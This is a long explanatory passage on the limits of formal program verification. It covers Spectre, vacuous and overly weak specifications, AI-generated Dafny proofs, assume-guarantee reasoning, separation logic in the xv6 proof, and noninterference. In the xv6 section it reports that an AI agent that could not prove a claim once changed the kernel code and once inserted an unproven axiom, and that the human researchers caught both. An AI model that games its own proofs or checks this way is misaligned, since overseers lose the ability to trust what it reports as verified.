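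Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols during a study that took more than eight months. They found none, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Over one year, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals directly, because the verified systems were small research prototypes and the unverified ones were large products with many users.

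Their explanation is that a bug in verified code can survive only if the specification or the verifier has a matching bug that hides it, while glue code has no second check.

### Spectre and the missing clock

Hardware can break a theorem's assumptions even when all the software is correct. A proof of integrity, for example, assumes that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program that repeatedly reads memory can flip bits in nearby memory it has no right to change. This effect, known as Rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

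Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, needs no hardware fault in this sense. It uses a normal feature of fast processors called speculative execution. Consider this code, which checks that i is within the bounds of an array before using it:

```
if i < n then
    y := table[64 × data[i]]
```

If the processor has to wait for n, it predicts the result of the test and carries on. An attacker can first supply many valid values of i, so that the processor predicts success, and then a value that is too large. The processor reads a secret byte from beyond the end of `data` and uses it to choose an entry in `table`. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards y and restores its registers, but the chosen entry stays in the cache. The attacker can then time a read of each entry to find the fast one and work out the secret.

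In a typical formal model, the processor's state consists of registers and memory, and each instruction changes that state. When i is too large, the model skips the second line, so the secret is never read. The model omits the cache that would record the mistaken guess and the clock an attacker would use to detect it. A proof that the program reveals nothing can therefore be valid for this model and still give no protection against the attack.

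The seL4 developers added protections for Intel processors in 2018. One build option protects against Meltdown, an attack that reads the kernel's memory directly, by keeping most of the kernel out of a program's memory map while the program runs. Another option clears the processor's record of past branches when the kernel switches between programs.

Their longer-term answer is time protection, which Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser described in 2019. One program can learn about another through timing only if the other has changed the state of hardware they share. The kernel therefore divides the shared caches between security domains and gives each domain its own copy of the kernel. When it switches domains, it also resets the caches and predictors inside the core. This reset may take longer if the previous domain has changed more data, which would reveal something about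 that domain. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next domain.

Software cannot fully reset this state without hardware support. The researchers found that mainstream Intel and Arm processors offered no complete way to reset it, and others later added an instruction to do so to an open-source RISC-V processor. Time protection also works only between domains, so it does not stop code from speculatively reading secrets within its own domain.

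A proof of time protection would have to show that the time each instruction takes depends only on hardware state that belongs to the current domain or that the kernel has reset. It would not require the actual number of clock cycles. Researchers at UNSW Sydney had not yet finished this proof as of September 2026.

Another approach is to verify the processor itself. *Granite* (2026) describes proofs that a processor design, including versions with branch predictors, obeys a contract about its results and what it may leak. The contract is about 700 lines long and covers part of the RISC-V instruction set. Users no longer have to trust the detailed circuit design, but they still have to trust a model of the memory system and the tool that converts the design into a standard hardware language.

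### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no extension of this kind could be enough. His article *Program Verification: The Very Idea* challenged Hoare's claim that pure deduction could in principle reveal all the consequences of running a program.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, so the conclusion is only as certain as they are. In the division routine, one premise is that after r := r − y, the variable r holds the old value of r minus y. Fetzer saw two ways to understand this premise. If it describes an abstract machine, it is true by definition, and the conclusion is certain but is not about any physical computer. If it describes a physical computer, it is a claim about what electrical circuits will do, which people can support only by observation and which might turn out to be false.

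On either reading, the proof doesn't guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Verifying the compiler and the processor design replaces some premises with others closer to the physics, but it can't prove that the physical machine matches its description. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* similarly concludes that a security proof can't establish the link between its model and real execution, because that link isn't among the proof's premises.

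A proof cannot guarantee that its assumptions hold. The same is true of an engineer's calculations for a bridge, which cannot guarantee that the steel is as strong as assumed but do show which of its properties to test. Defenders of verification argue that a proof is useful in the same way, because it replaces uncertainty about every possible run of a program with uncertainty about a shorter list of assumptions, many of which people can test.

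Fonseca and colleagues found that most of the trusted base in their study was the operating system, the verifier's core and other large components, but they traced the bugs to interface code of typically a few hundred lines. They then built tests for those parts alone, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The seL4 Foundation tests seL4 in a similar way. It runs hundreds of tests for every change and focuses particularly on hardware operations, such as caching, that the proof assumes are correct. The small defects it has found in verified configurations were in the unproved parts: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and start-up code.

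Testing an assumption is harder when nobody knows how it might fail. seL4's developers explicitly excluded timing from the confidentiality proof they published in 2013, five years before anyone published a way to use speculative execution to read secrets through that gap. Because of that exclusion, the attack, Spectre, did not contradict the proof.

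## Can "unwanted behaviour" be written as a specification?

To prove that a program never misbehaves, someone must first write down what counts as misbehaving. Engineers can compare a model of a processor with a real processor, but a specification has to match what people want, which often exists only as a rough idea or a page of prose. No proof can establish that match. How much this matters depends on the kind of behaviour people want to exclude.

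Crashes and memory errors are the easiest unwanted behaviours to specify, because the programming language already defines them. For example, the verification language Dafny tries to prove that every program it checks never reads past the end of a list, even if the programmer has written no specification. The no-crash theorems for 123 libraries likewise needed no description of what each library is for. But such theorems permit any wrong answer. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give an example of a binary search that Dafny would still accept if a programmer changed its return statements to report any position.

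When a published standard defines the correct behaviour, the remaining work is to translate its prose into logic. Two careful readers can still translate an ambiguous passage differently, as happens with the C standard.

A security policy sets out who may read or change what. The general rule can be short, but applying it requires facts about a particular system, such as which memory belongs to the brake controller. A proof that the system follows the policy also requires a description of what attackers can do. If real attackers can do more than the description allows, the system may be insecure despite the proof.

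Some harm depends on what people are trying to do. In xv6, the command `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell. That is damage if the user mistyped a file name, but not if the user is testing how the system copes without a shell. The machine takes the same steps in both cases, so a specification that mentions only the machine can't forbid one without forbidding the other. Designers could instead specify, for example, that the system must ask for confirmation before overwriting a program, and prove that it does, but some users would still confirm without reading. Much of the harm that an AI system might do also depends on people's intentions. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a LessWrong essay, attributes such failures to people's "shoulds" being wrong, rather than to an error by the computer.

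### A sorting routine that returns nothing

People can misstate even a simple purpose. Heiser's weak specification for sorting at least required a result of the right length. A still weaker one requires only that the result is in order:

```
for every i with 0 ≤ i < length(out) − 1:
    out[i] ≤ out[i+1]
```

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a routine consisting only of `return []` satisfies this. The empty list has length 0, so `i` would have to be at least 0 and less than −1. No such `i` exists, so nothing can violate the condition, and the proof succeeds.

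The missing condition, which completed Heiser's specification, is that every number must occur in the result exactly as often as in the input. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], this excludes both the empty list and [1, 42, 100]. Together, the two conditions allow only one result: the smallest number, repeated as often as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

A specification can also be too strong. Suppose the programmer had written "out = input" as the second condition. No result could satisfy both conditions for an input that isn't already in order, so nobody could prove any sorting routine correct. The programmer would notice a problem, though perhaps only after searching the code for a bug that isn't there. When a postcondition is too weak, the proof succeeds, so the programmer gets no such warning.

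### Proofs from impossible assumptions

The repaired postcondition offers no protection if the precondition can never hold. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a non-empty list of n tickets, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and writes this precondition by mistake:

The n entries are all different, and each is a whole number from 1 to n − 1.

For three tickets, this requires three different numbers chosen from 1 and 2. No non-empty list can satisfy it, because there is always one more entry than there are allowed values. A Hoare triple covers only runs that start with the precondition true. There are no such runs here, so the triple is true whatever the program does, and `return []` meets the specification again. A valid proof like this, which excludes nothing, is called vacuous.

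If another verified program calls the routine, its proof must show that the precondition holds. If the precondition is impossible, that proof will fail and expose the mistake. There is no such safeguard if the calling code is unverified, or if the impossible assumption is about the outside world, such as what a network delivers.

Contradictions can also come from code that nobody has written yet. Tomb and Joshi describe a function, `Find`, that has a specification but no implementation. `Find` is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions, where the entry is the number the caller wants. Another routine uses it to look for 47 in the list [42, 43], between positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the specification is impossible to satisfy, and Dafny proves from it that the entry found is 45. Letting `Find` return position 0 would not remove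 the contradiction, because 47 isn't in the list.

By default, Dafny reports this proof as a success. Tomb and Joshi, who work at Amazon, added a check for contradictory assumptions. The solver proves a claim by showing that its negation contradicts the assumptions, and it can list the statements it used to reach that contradiction. If the negated claim isn't on the list, the assumptions contradict each other, and Dafny issues a warning.

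On four collections of working Dafny code, the check produced about 700 warnings. Most concerned assumptions or assertions that the proofs didn't need, but 69 came from a contradiction, since corrected, in the background axioms that Dafny supplies. On one of the collections, the new check produced 78 warnings, while an older check, which has the tool try to prove "false" at various points in the program, produced 2,897. Tomb and Joshi considered 2,897 too many for developers to sort through.

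Vacuous specifications have let bugs through verification. In January 2022 Notional Finance found that a verified program it was running on a blockchain allowed double-spending. According to Goldweber and colleagues, part of the specification was vacuous, and people who inspected it had not noticed.

### What a 99 per cent acceptance rate measures

Such gaps matter more when AI writes the specification, the program and the proof together. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three points, or "surfaces", at which verification of AI-written code can fail:

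- Acceptance: the verifier must report no errors.
- Binding: at least one of the program's postconditions must refer to a condition defined in the separate specification.
- Fidelity: the specification must capture what the user wanted.

The specification file may define exactly the right condition for a routine that should return the largest number in a list, but if the routine's postcondition never mentions that condition, Dafny does not prove that the routine meets it. Now suppose the postcondition does mention the condition, but the condition requires only that the result is at least 0. A routine that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] then passes on acceptance and binding but fails on fidelity, because the condition does not require the result to be the largest number.

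The researchers checked acceptance and binding for a published method that generates a program in Dafny, verifies it and then translates it into Python. They ran the method with the model Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises, with ten attempts at each exercise. The last two columns are percentages out of the accepted programs.

| Exercises | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Passed binding check |
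|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The 99.1 per cent figure is therefore the share of HumanEval attempts in which Dafny found no error. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition. Dafny still proved that these programs always finish, among other things, but it had no general statement about their results to prove. The method's prompt includes expected results for a few test cases, but Dafny assumes these during the proof and checks them only when the program runs.

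The programs themselves were mostly good, and 92.6 per cent of the HumanEval attempts passed the original tests. But the evidence for this comes from the tests, not the proofs.

The 1.9 per cent is not the share of meaningful proofs either, because a postcondition written directly in the program, such as "the result is twice x", can be meaningful and still fail the binding check. A named condition that is always true passes it. The results also come from one model and one style of prompt, and the example in that prompt has no postcondition. They show that an acceptance rate can mean little, but not how often AI-written proofs in general are vacuous.

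The researchers also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects components that fail the binding check. Emergence AI, which develops the system, reports in *VCG* that it added this rule because an audit before launch found that about 27 per cent of the components Dafny had accepted did not refer to the specification.

Even with the rule enforced, a specification could still differ from the requirement. VCG produced 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of exercises in the language Rust, and 124 (11.5 per cent) failed hidden tests. For a larger set called VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8 per cent). Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust. The specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the tests were then checked more directly. This included running the postconditions on right and wrong answers, and only 535 specifications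 (41 per cent) passed. So even a verified program that gives the right answers may have a specification that also accepts wrong ones.

### Proofs that nobody reads

The best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. The theorem's author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Errors come to light, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

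They argued that program proofs could never go through this process because they are long, shallow and dull. Nobody would read one, let alone retell or reuse it, so people could believe such proofs only "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would still not know how reliable or safe the program was, or what would happen outside its limits. They also expected designers who trusted the message to leave out safeguards, which would make any failure worse. They thought no real program would ever pass a verifier anyway, because every complex human product is imperfect.

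"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" also raises an objection about specifications. A requirement is informal and a program is formal, so somebody must at some point take an informal step from one to the other. Agreement between a program and its specification is good evidence only if the two were derived independently. In practice, programmers change the program after looking at the specification, and change the specification after seeing the program fail. Real requirements are also long, peculiar and constantly changing. The French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill.

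The paper was controversial from the start. Leslie Lamport replied to it in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year. He later wrote that its observations were excellent but its conclusions were wrong, because it compared sensible engineering without verification to an unrealistic view of verification that only naive supporters held. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that when Harry Lewis included the paper in a collection of classics, one of Lewis's colleagues accused it of "polemical overreach".

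Computer checking has answered most of De Millo and his co-authors' argument that proofs of programs are worthless because nobody will read them. They were right that nobody would read the proofs. Their imaginary proof had 67 lines for each line of program, and the xv6 proof has about 240. But the evidence is against their conclusion. Years of random testing found no wrong-code errors in the verified middle part of CompCert, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols they studied.

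One of the paper's examples also supports checking proofs by machine. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, claimed to have proved contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A proof assistant would have rejected at least one of the proofs.

Social checking still matters for proof assistants, because people find their bugs by using them widely and trying to break them. People also learn why a result is true by reading its proof, which they cannot do when the proof runs to millions of lines and nobody reads it.

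The argument about specifications still holds, and AI has made it more pressing. When one model writes both the program and its specification, the two are no longer independent. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when models were given a written requirement together with incorrect code, they sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak or that repeated the code's mistake. More advanced prompting did not fully solve the problem.

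### Ways to test a specification

Some weaknesses in a specification can be found without running or proving anything. Goldweber and colleagues built a checker that looks for postconditions that ignore the input or leave part of the result unrestricted. It would flag the first sorting specification because the ordering condition doesn't refer to the input. It also led them to a mistake in the specification of an Amazon encryption library. The library's code appeared correct, but an encryption routine that always returned a single zero byte would also have met the specification.

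Another method is to run the specification. If a computer can evaluate the conditions, a tool can generate thousands of random inputs and results and look for wrong results that the specification accepts. The ordering condition, for example, accepts [] as the sorted form of [3, 1]. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, used random testing to find overly weak specifications in widely used benchmarks for verified code. According to a summary of their work, people had written these specifications, and about 10 per cent were affected. Sergey (2026) reports that random testing did better than symbolic methods at finding faults in AI-written Lean specifications. However, testing covers only the cases generated, and a condition about infinitely many values may be impossible to run.

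People can also test a specification by trying to prove consequences they expect it to have. For sorting, a tester might try to prove that the specification rejects [42, 500] as the result for [42, 1, 500]. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, this proof fails. The tester can then prove that the specification accepts the wrong result, which confirms the mistake in the specification.

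Goldweber and colleagues used this method on QBFT, a protocol that lets the computers in a blockchain network agree on the next block even if some of them are malicious. They tried to prove that an attacker can copy signatures from one kind of message and send them in another, as a real attacker could, but the specification did not allow it. The protocol's safety proof had passed despite this mistake and two others, but it stopped working when they corrected this one. The other two had let participants use signatures they had never received, and the unrealistic limit on the attacker had hidden the effects.

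We can measure how much a specification excludes by adding faults to a correct program and counting how many of the faulty versions the specification rejects. A specification that requires only ordered output, for example, would accept a sorting routine that drops the last entry. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2024) scores specifications this way, and also on whether they accept the correct program on a set of tests. The scores agreed closely with people's judgements of the specifications.

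A tool can also alter the specification instead of the program. For example, it might replace ≤ with < in the ordering condition, which forbids repeated numbers. If the proof still succeeds, the program satisfies a stricter specification than the original, and somebody should ask whether the difference was intentional. The proof succeeds for `return []` but fails for a correct sorting routine, because lists can contain repeated numbers.

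In the experiments by Goldweber and colleagues, 61 altered specifications passed in this way, and the researchers judged 13 of them to be false alarms. One of the others, for a verified file server, showed that the specification would accept a server that returned an error for every request to write a file. The server's developers confirmed this as a known issue. In total, the researchers used their methods to find ten mistakes in the specifications of six verified systems, all of which the developers confirmed.

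These techniques also work on AI-written specifications, but they only produce hints or test particular cases. A person must still decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. Kim (2026), in a keynote at a programming-languages conference, recommended both proving a property and using random testing to check whether it holds on the real system.

Reviewers from outside a project can question assumptions that its developers take for granted. *The Verification Facade* (2026), by the security consultancy Symbolic Software, reports sixteen vulnerabilities in six cryptography projects advertised as verified, and says that some came from wrong specifications. The article criticises tools made by the company Cryspen. Two months earlier, Bhargavan had written on Cryspen's website, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), that developers need to say precisely what they have verified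 and against which specification. Reviewers then know which statements to examine.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that review can also fail, because even experts can overlook subtle errors in what a specification means. Writing a specification carefully sometimes exposes bugs before anything is proved. Writing one for part of the Linux kernel's isolation code exposed a parsing bug, according to a post by Natalie Klaus on Runtime Verification's blog *Correctness Is Not Optional*. In the same project, AI sometimes got the specification wrong.

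All these checks compare a specification with something else people or models have produced, such as a program, a set of examples or a reviewer's expectations. If both reflect the same misunderstanding, the check passes. A payroll specification that leaves out the downhill rate will pass every test written by people who have never heard of that rate, and only someone who knows how the railway pays its staff can point out the omission.

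## When do proofs about the parts prove something about the whole?

Ten components with 1,000 states each have 10,000 states in total when examined separately, but together they can have up to 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint states. A computer that examined a billion joint states per second would need about 30 trillion years to get through them all. Researchers call this growth state explosion, and it is a major reason for verifying large systems in parts. But a proof about one component establishes only a local property, stated in terms of that component and its interface. People usually want a global property, which concerns the whole system in its environment.

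*Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) compares checking a whole model with checking its parts, using a standard protocol called two-phase commit. A manager asks several databases whether they can carry out a transaction, then tells them all to commit if every one is ready and to abort otherwise. One database must never commit while another aborts. With nine databases, the model checker TLC proved this in nearly ten minutes after generating over 10 million states. With ten, it had checked over 48 million states after an hour and had not finished. When the researchers split the same model into four components, the check took 92 seconds and never needed more than 261,002 states.

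A badly divided system can take longer to check than an undivided one. Dardik and colleagues' tool uses rules of thumb to pick a few promising groupings and tries them in parallel.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Most components work correctly only if their surroundings behave. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes that dependence explicit. Its basic rule is:

If M₁ has property G whenever its surroundings have property A, and M₂ has property A whatever its surroundings do, then M₁ and M₂ together have property G.

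Suppose M₂ is a temperature sensor and M₁ is a display that uses each reading to look up a message in a table with entries 0 to 100. Let G be the property that the display never looks outside the table. The display alone does not guarantee G, because a reading of 5,000 would make it look outside the table. So let A be the property that every reading lies between 0 and 100.

The first proof connects the display to an imaginary sensor that can send any number from 0 to 100 at any time, and shows that every lookup stays inside the table. The second shows that the real sensor always limits its readings to that range. Neither proof covers the joint states of the two real components. If an engineer later replaces the sensor, only the second proof has to be redone.

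Choosing A is the hard part. If A allowed any 32-bit number, the proof about the display would fail. If it allowed only 0 to 50, the proof about the sensor would fail, because the sensor can report a higher number on a hot day.

Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) used such pairs of assumptions and guarantees in *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, on NASA's model of the controls of a twin-engine airliner. One requirement was that the autopilot can climb at a chosen rate. The team derived it from four smaller properties:

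- If the pilot selects flight-path mode and gives no manual pitch or roll command, the flight-path controller is engaged.
- Flight-path mode and altitude mode are never active together.
- Outside altitude mode, the altitude controller sends no commands.
- While engaged, the flight-path controller sends commands that maintain the chosen flight path.

So in flight-path mode, the altitude controller cannot interfere, and the flight-path controller steers towards the chosen climb. But the requirement is about the aircraft, and the team needed an assumption to link it to these four properties, which are all about commands. They proved that the controller commands the nose upwards when the climb is too slow, and assumed that the aircraft would then climb faster. Experts confirmed this assumption, but nobody proved it. All but eight of the requirements needed assumptions about the aircraft's physics.

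### When each component depends on the other

In the display example, the sensor's guarantee holds unconditionally, but often each component relies on the other. Suppose P and Q pass a number back and forth. P starts by sending 0, then adds 2 to each number it receives and sends the result back. Q does the same but adds 4. We can prove that P sends only even numbers as long as Q has sent only even numbers so far, and that Q sends only even numbers as long as P has.

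We can conclude that both components always send even numbers, although the reasoning looks circular because each guarantee is the other's assumption. If an odd number were ever sent, there would be a first one. The component that sent it would have received only even numbers until then, and we have proved that such a component sends an even number. This argument works for safety properties in general, provided that each component's next step depends only on what the other has already done.

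The same reasoning fails for liveness. Suppose each of two processes is guaranteed to act eventually once the other has acted. If neither ever acts, both guarantees hold because neither condition is met, but the conclusion that both eventually act is false. The argument about the first violation does not apply because the failure does not happen at any particular moment, since each process might always still act later.

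To prove liveness, one has to break the circle, for example by showing that one process acts without waiting. Another way is to put the things that processes wait for in a fixed order, as kernels do with locks. If core 1 holds lock X and waits for Y, while core 2 holds Y and waits for X, neither can ever continue. In the proof of the xv6 kernel, Kaashoek and Zeldovich give each lock a rank, and every piece of code that takes a lock must come with a proof that the new lock ranks above all those the core already holds. In a circle of waiting cores, each core would be waiting for a lock that ranks above every lock it holds, so the ranks would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to where they started, which is impossible.

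Together, the local checks of lock ranks prevent deadlock across the whole system. The main xv6 theorem covers only safety, so it does not include this result. One function breaks the rank order. When the kernel discards the last reference to a deleted file, it requests a lock that can put a process to sleep while it still holds an ordinary lock. The proof shows that no other thread can hold or be waiting for the requested lock in this case, so the request succeeds at once.

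### The frame rule

Components such as the sensor and the display interact through a narrow interface, but functions inside a kernel share one memory. A stray write in any function could therefore corrupt any other function's data.

Suppose memory cell a contains 5 and a program writes 7 to cell b. Does a still contain 5? It does unless a and b are two names for the same cell. In ordinary Hoare logic, the proof has to rule this out explicitly, and for 1,000 cells there are 499,500 pairs to keep apart. Separation logic avoids this with a special form of "and". P ∗ R means that P and R both hold, and that they describe separate parts of memory. The frame rule then says:

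From {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

Here P describes the memory that C uses, and R, the frame, can describe anything else. From the fact that writing 7 to b makes b contain 7, the rule gives

{b contains some value ∗ a contains 5} b := 7 {b contains 7 ∗ a contains 5}

The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic, unlike an ordinary one, also requires C to stay within the memory that P describes. If C wrote to a, nobody could prove the original triple, which mentions only b.

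The xv6 proof relies on this rule throughout. For example, the first instruction of the function that takes a lock puts 1 into register a4. Its specification mentions only a4, the program counter and the instruction itself. Anything else known at that point in the proof, about other registers, the lock or the rest of memory, still holds after the instruction runs. The rule works the same way when one function calls another.

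The seL4 team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves every invariant. With the frame rule, a function whose specification gives it no access to the file system cannot damage it, and this needs no separate proof.

Separate ownership creates a new way to write a vacuous specification. A precondition that accidentally mentions the same cell twice, such as "a contains 5 ∗ a contains 5", can never hold, because a cell is not separate from itself. A specification may also include an invariant that no real machine could satisfy. Kaashoek and Zeldovich guard against vacuous specifications in the theorem that joins the local proofs together. That theorem concerns only the model of the machine, and its proof must establish every invariant from an actual starting state, including the exact bytes on the disk.

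### Tokens for links

A file in xv6 can appear in several directories under different names. The file's record on disk, called an inode, stores a link count, which must equal the number of directory entries that point to the file. If the count is too low, the kernel may delete a file that is still in use, and if it is too high, the kernel never frees the file's space.

This property is global because checking it directly would mean searching every directory. The kernel cannot do that during a system call, because it locks only the few inodes involved while other cores change the rest of the file system.

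The proof makes the property local by using tokens that exist only in the proof. A directory owns one token for each of its links to a file. Raising the file's link count creates a token and lowering it uses one up. The rules of separation logic forbid copying a token or creating one any other way. The file's own invariant is only that its link count equals the number of tokens for that file.

Suppose a file has one entry in directory a and another in directory b, and a user deletes the entry in a. The table shows who owns the tokens.

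| Moment | Directory a | Directory b | System call | Link count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| After removing the entry from a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After lowering the count | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number of tokens matches the link count in every row. Owning a token also proves that the count is at least 1, so lowering it cannot take it below zero. The proof does not depend on what is in directory b, or even on whether b exists.

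In the middle row, the file has one entry but a link count of 2, and a power failure at that moment could leave the disk inconsistent. xv6 prevents this by collecting changes in a log and committing them together after all the file operations in progress have finished. At that point no operation holds a token, so every token belongs to a directory and the link counts match the entries.

Each directory contains an entry called "..", which points to its parent and counts as a link to it. The tokens for directories therefore also record which directory is the parent, so that the proof can show that the kernel lowers the parent's link count when it deletes a subdirectory.

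Trying to prove the local invariants exposed a bug in xv6. If one process deleted a directory that another was still using, xv6 let the second process create files in the deleted directory and follow ".." out of it, which could crash the kernel. The proof failed because it required every directory that contains names to still be part of the file system.

A bug in one function can also make the proof of another fail. When xv6 creates a file, it marks an unused inode as taken, releases its locks, and then looks the inode up again. The proof has to show that no other thread changed the inode in between. The AI agent could not show this. On one attempt it changed the kernel's code to avoid the gap, and on another it added an axiom, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught both. The claim had been impossible to prove because the function that releases inodes had a bug.

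Some properties are hard to prove by considering one operation at a time. Each file operation may add only a limited number of blocks to the log. When a process looks up a path such as `/a/../b/../c`, other processes may be deleting each directory along the way, and the lookup then has to finish each deletion. It stays within the limit only because each deletion has already put the same block in the log. To prove this, the agent had to track what several operations added to the log.

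### How refinement can leak a secret

The methods described so far combine proofs about different components. Refinement instead combines proofs about different levels of detail, and it is just as reliable for many properties.

Confidentiality is an exception, as seL4's yield call showed. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a smaller example. A system holds a secret bit h and outputs 0, 1 or h, with the choice left open. Its possible runs, written as (secret, output), are

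(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)

Someone who sees the output learns nothing about the secret, because either output is possible with either secret. A program that always outputs the secret, h, has only the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The specification allows both runs, so the program refines the specification, yet it reveals the secret every time.

Replacing a simple data structure with a faster one that refines it can also break noninterference. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program in which several threads share a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed. If each stack operation happens in a single step, no thread scheduler can force a public variable to equal a secret one. A scheduler can do this if the program instead uses a published concurrent stack that refines the single-step one. The paper therefore defines a stronger form of refinement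 that preserves noninterference.

### Properties of sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider explain the failure by distinguishing two kinds of property. A trace is a record of one run of a system, and a system can be described by the set T of all its possible traces. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces. The system satisfies the property if every possible run is acceptable (T ⊆ P). All safety and liveness properties are trace properties.

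If a system has the set of traces T, any refinement of it has a set of traces T′ ⊆ T. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it when T ⊆ P. It follows that T′ ⊆ P, so refinement preserves every trace property.

A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces, T, is one of those sets. A hyperproperty can therefore compare runs with one another. An example is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be under one second, which no single run can satisfy or violate. Refinement can remove some of the fastest runs and push the mean over the limit, so it does not always preserve the requirement.

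Noninterference is also a hyperproperty. Generalized noninterference, a version for systems with open choices, requires that for any two possible runs, a third run combines the secret inputs of the first with the public events of the second. In the example, the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1) require the run (0, 1). The program that outputs h does not have this run, so anyone who sees the output 1 can rule out 0 as the secret.

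Refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies them, so does every subset of it. One example is observational determinism, a stricter version of noninterference, which requires that any two runs that look the same to a public observer at the start continue to look the same. Refinement preserves it because removing runs cannot create a pair that differs. According to *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019), compilation also preserves all such hyperproperties if every trace of the compiled program is also a trace of the source. This holds only for what the traces record, which may leave out timing.

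The original system that outputs 0, 1 or h does not satisfy observational determinism, because two runs that look the same at the start can end in different outputs. To satisfy it, the designer would have to fix every publicly visible choice in the specification. The seL4 team similarly removed choices from its abstract specification before proving confidentiality.

Ordinary program logic can prove some hyperproperties if it considers two copies of the program at once. This is called self-composition. Write C′ for a copy of program C with every variable renamed, so that the copies cannot affect each other. To show that the public output of C does not depend on its secret, one proves

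{in = in′} C; C′ {out = out′}

with no condition on the secrets. If C is out := 2 × in, the proof is immediate. If C is out := in + secret, the inputs in = in′ = 3 with secrets 0 and 1 give outputs 3 and 4, and the proof fails.

Clarkson and Schneider showed that self-composition with k copies of a program works for any safety hyperproperty whose violations can always be shown with k runs, for some fixed number k. Each added copy enlarges the state space, so two copies of a program with 1,000 states can have a million joint states. The result does not cover generalized noninterference, because refuting it means showing that a certain run does not exist, and no finite collection of observed runs can show that. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (2021), Lamport and Schneider extended self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, including every security condition they had seen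 written as one.

### Connecting two secure systems

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two systems that each satisfy noninterference can produce a system that does not.

An example with two message counters, A and B, shows how. Each can send and receive any number of confidential messages. When a public stop signal arrives, each publishes whether the total number it has sent and received is odd or even. Taken separately, neither counter reveals anything about how many messages it received. If A publishes "odd", it may have received any number, because it could have sent one more or one fewer to make the total odd. The same is true of B.

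When A and B are connected, each sends all its messages to the other, and A also receives confidential messages from an outside user. Both count every message that passes between them, but only A counts those from the user. If the user sends one message and the counters exchange three, A's total is 4 and B's is 3, so A publishes "even" and B publishes "odd". Whenever the two results differ, anyone who sees both can tell that the user has sent an odd number of messages.

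Connecting systems removes runs, just as refinement does, because a run of the connected system must be possible for both A and B. On its own, A could hide a user's extra message by sending one more of its own. When the two are connected, B also counts the message A sent, so B's published result changes and the user's message is no longer hidden.

A trace property of A still holds when A is connected to other components, for the same reason that it holds after refinement. If every run of A is acceptable, so is A's part of every run of the connected system. The general rules for combining assumptions and guarantees, such as one by Abadi and Lamport, depend on this. McLean (1994) pointed out in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that those rules do not apply directly to security properties like generalized noninterference, which are not trace properties.

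### Conditions that restore composition

One remedy is to restrict how the systems are connected. If B sent its messages to a third party instead of A, A would no longer count them and B could vary their number freely, so comparing the two published results would reveal nothing. The leak depends on feedback, meaning messages that flow both ways. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback preserves noninterference. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

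Another remedy is to prove a stronger property of each part. The table compares four properties, using results from McLean and from *A General Theory of Security Properties* by Zakinthinos and Lee (1997). The last two columns show whether the property holds for the connected system whenever both parts have it.

| Property | What it requires | One-way connection | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
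| Generalized noninterference | Any possible secret inputs can occur with any possible public events | yes | not always |
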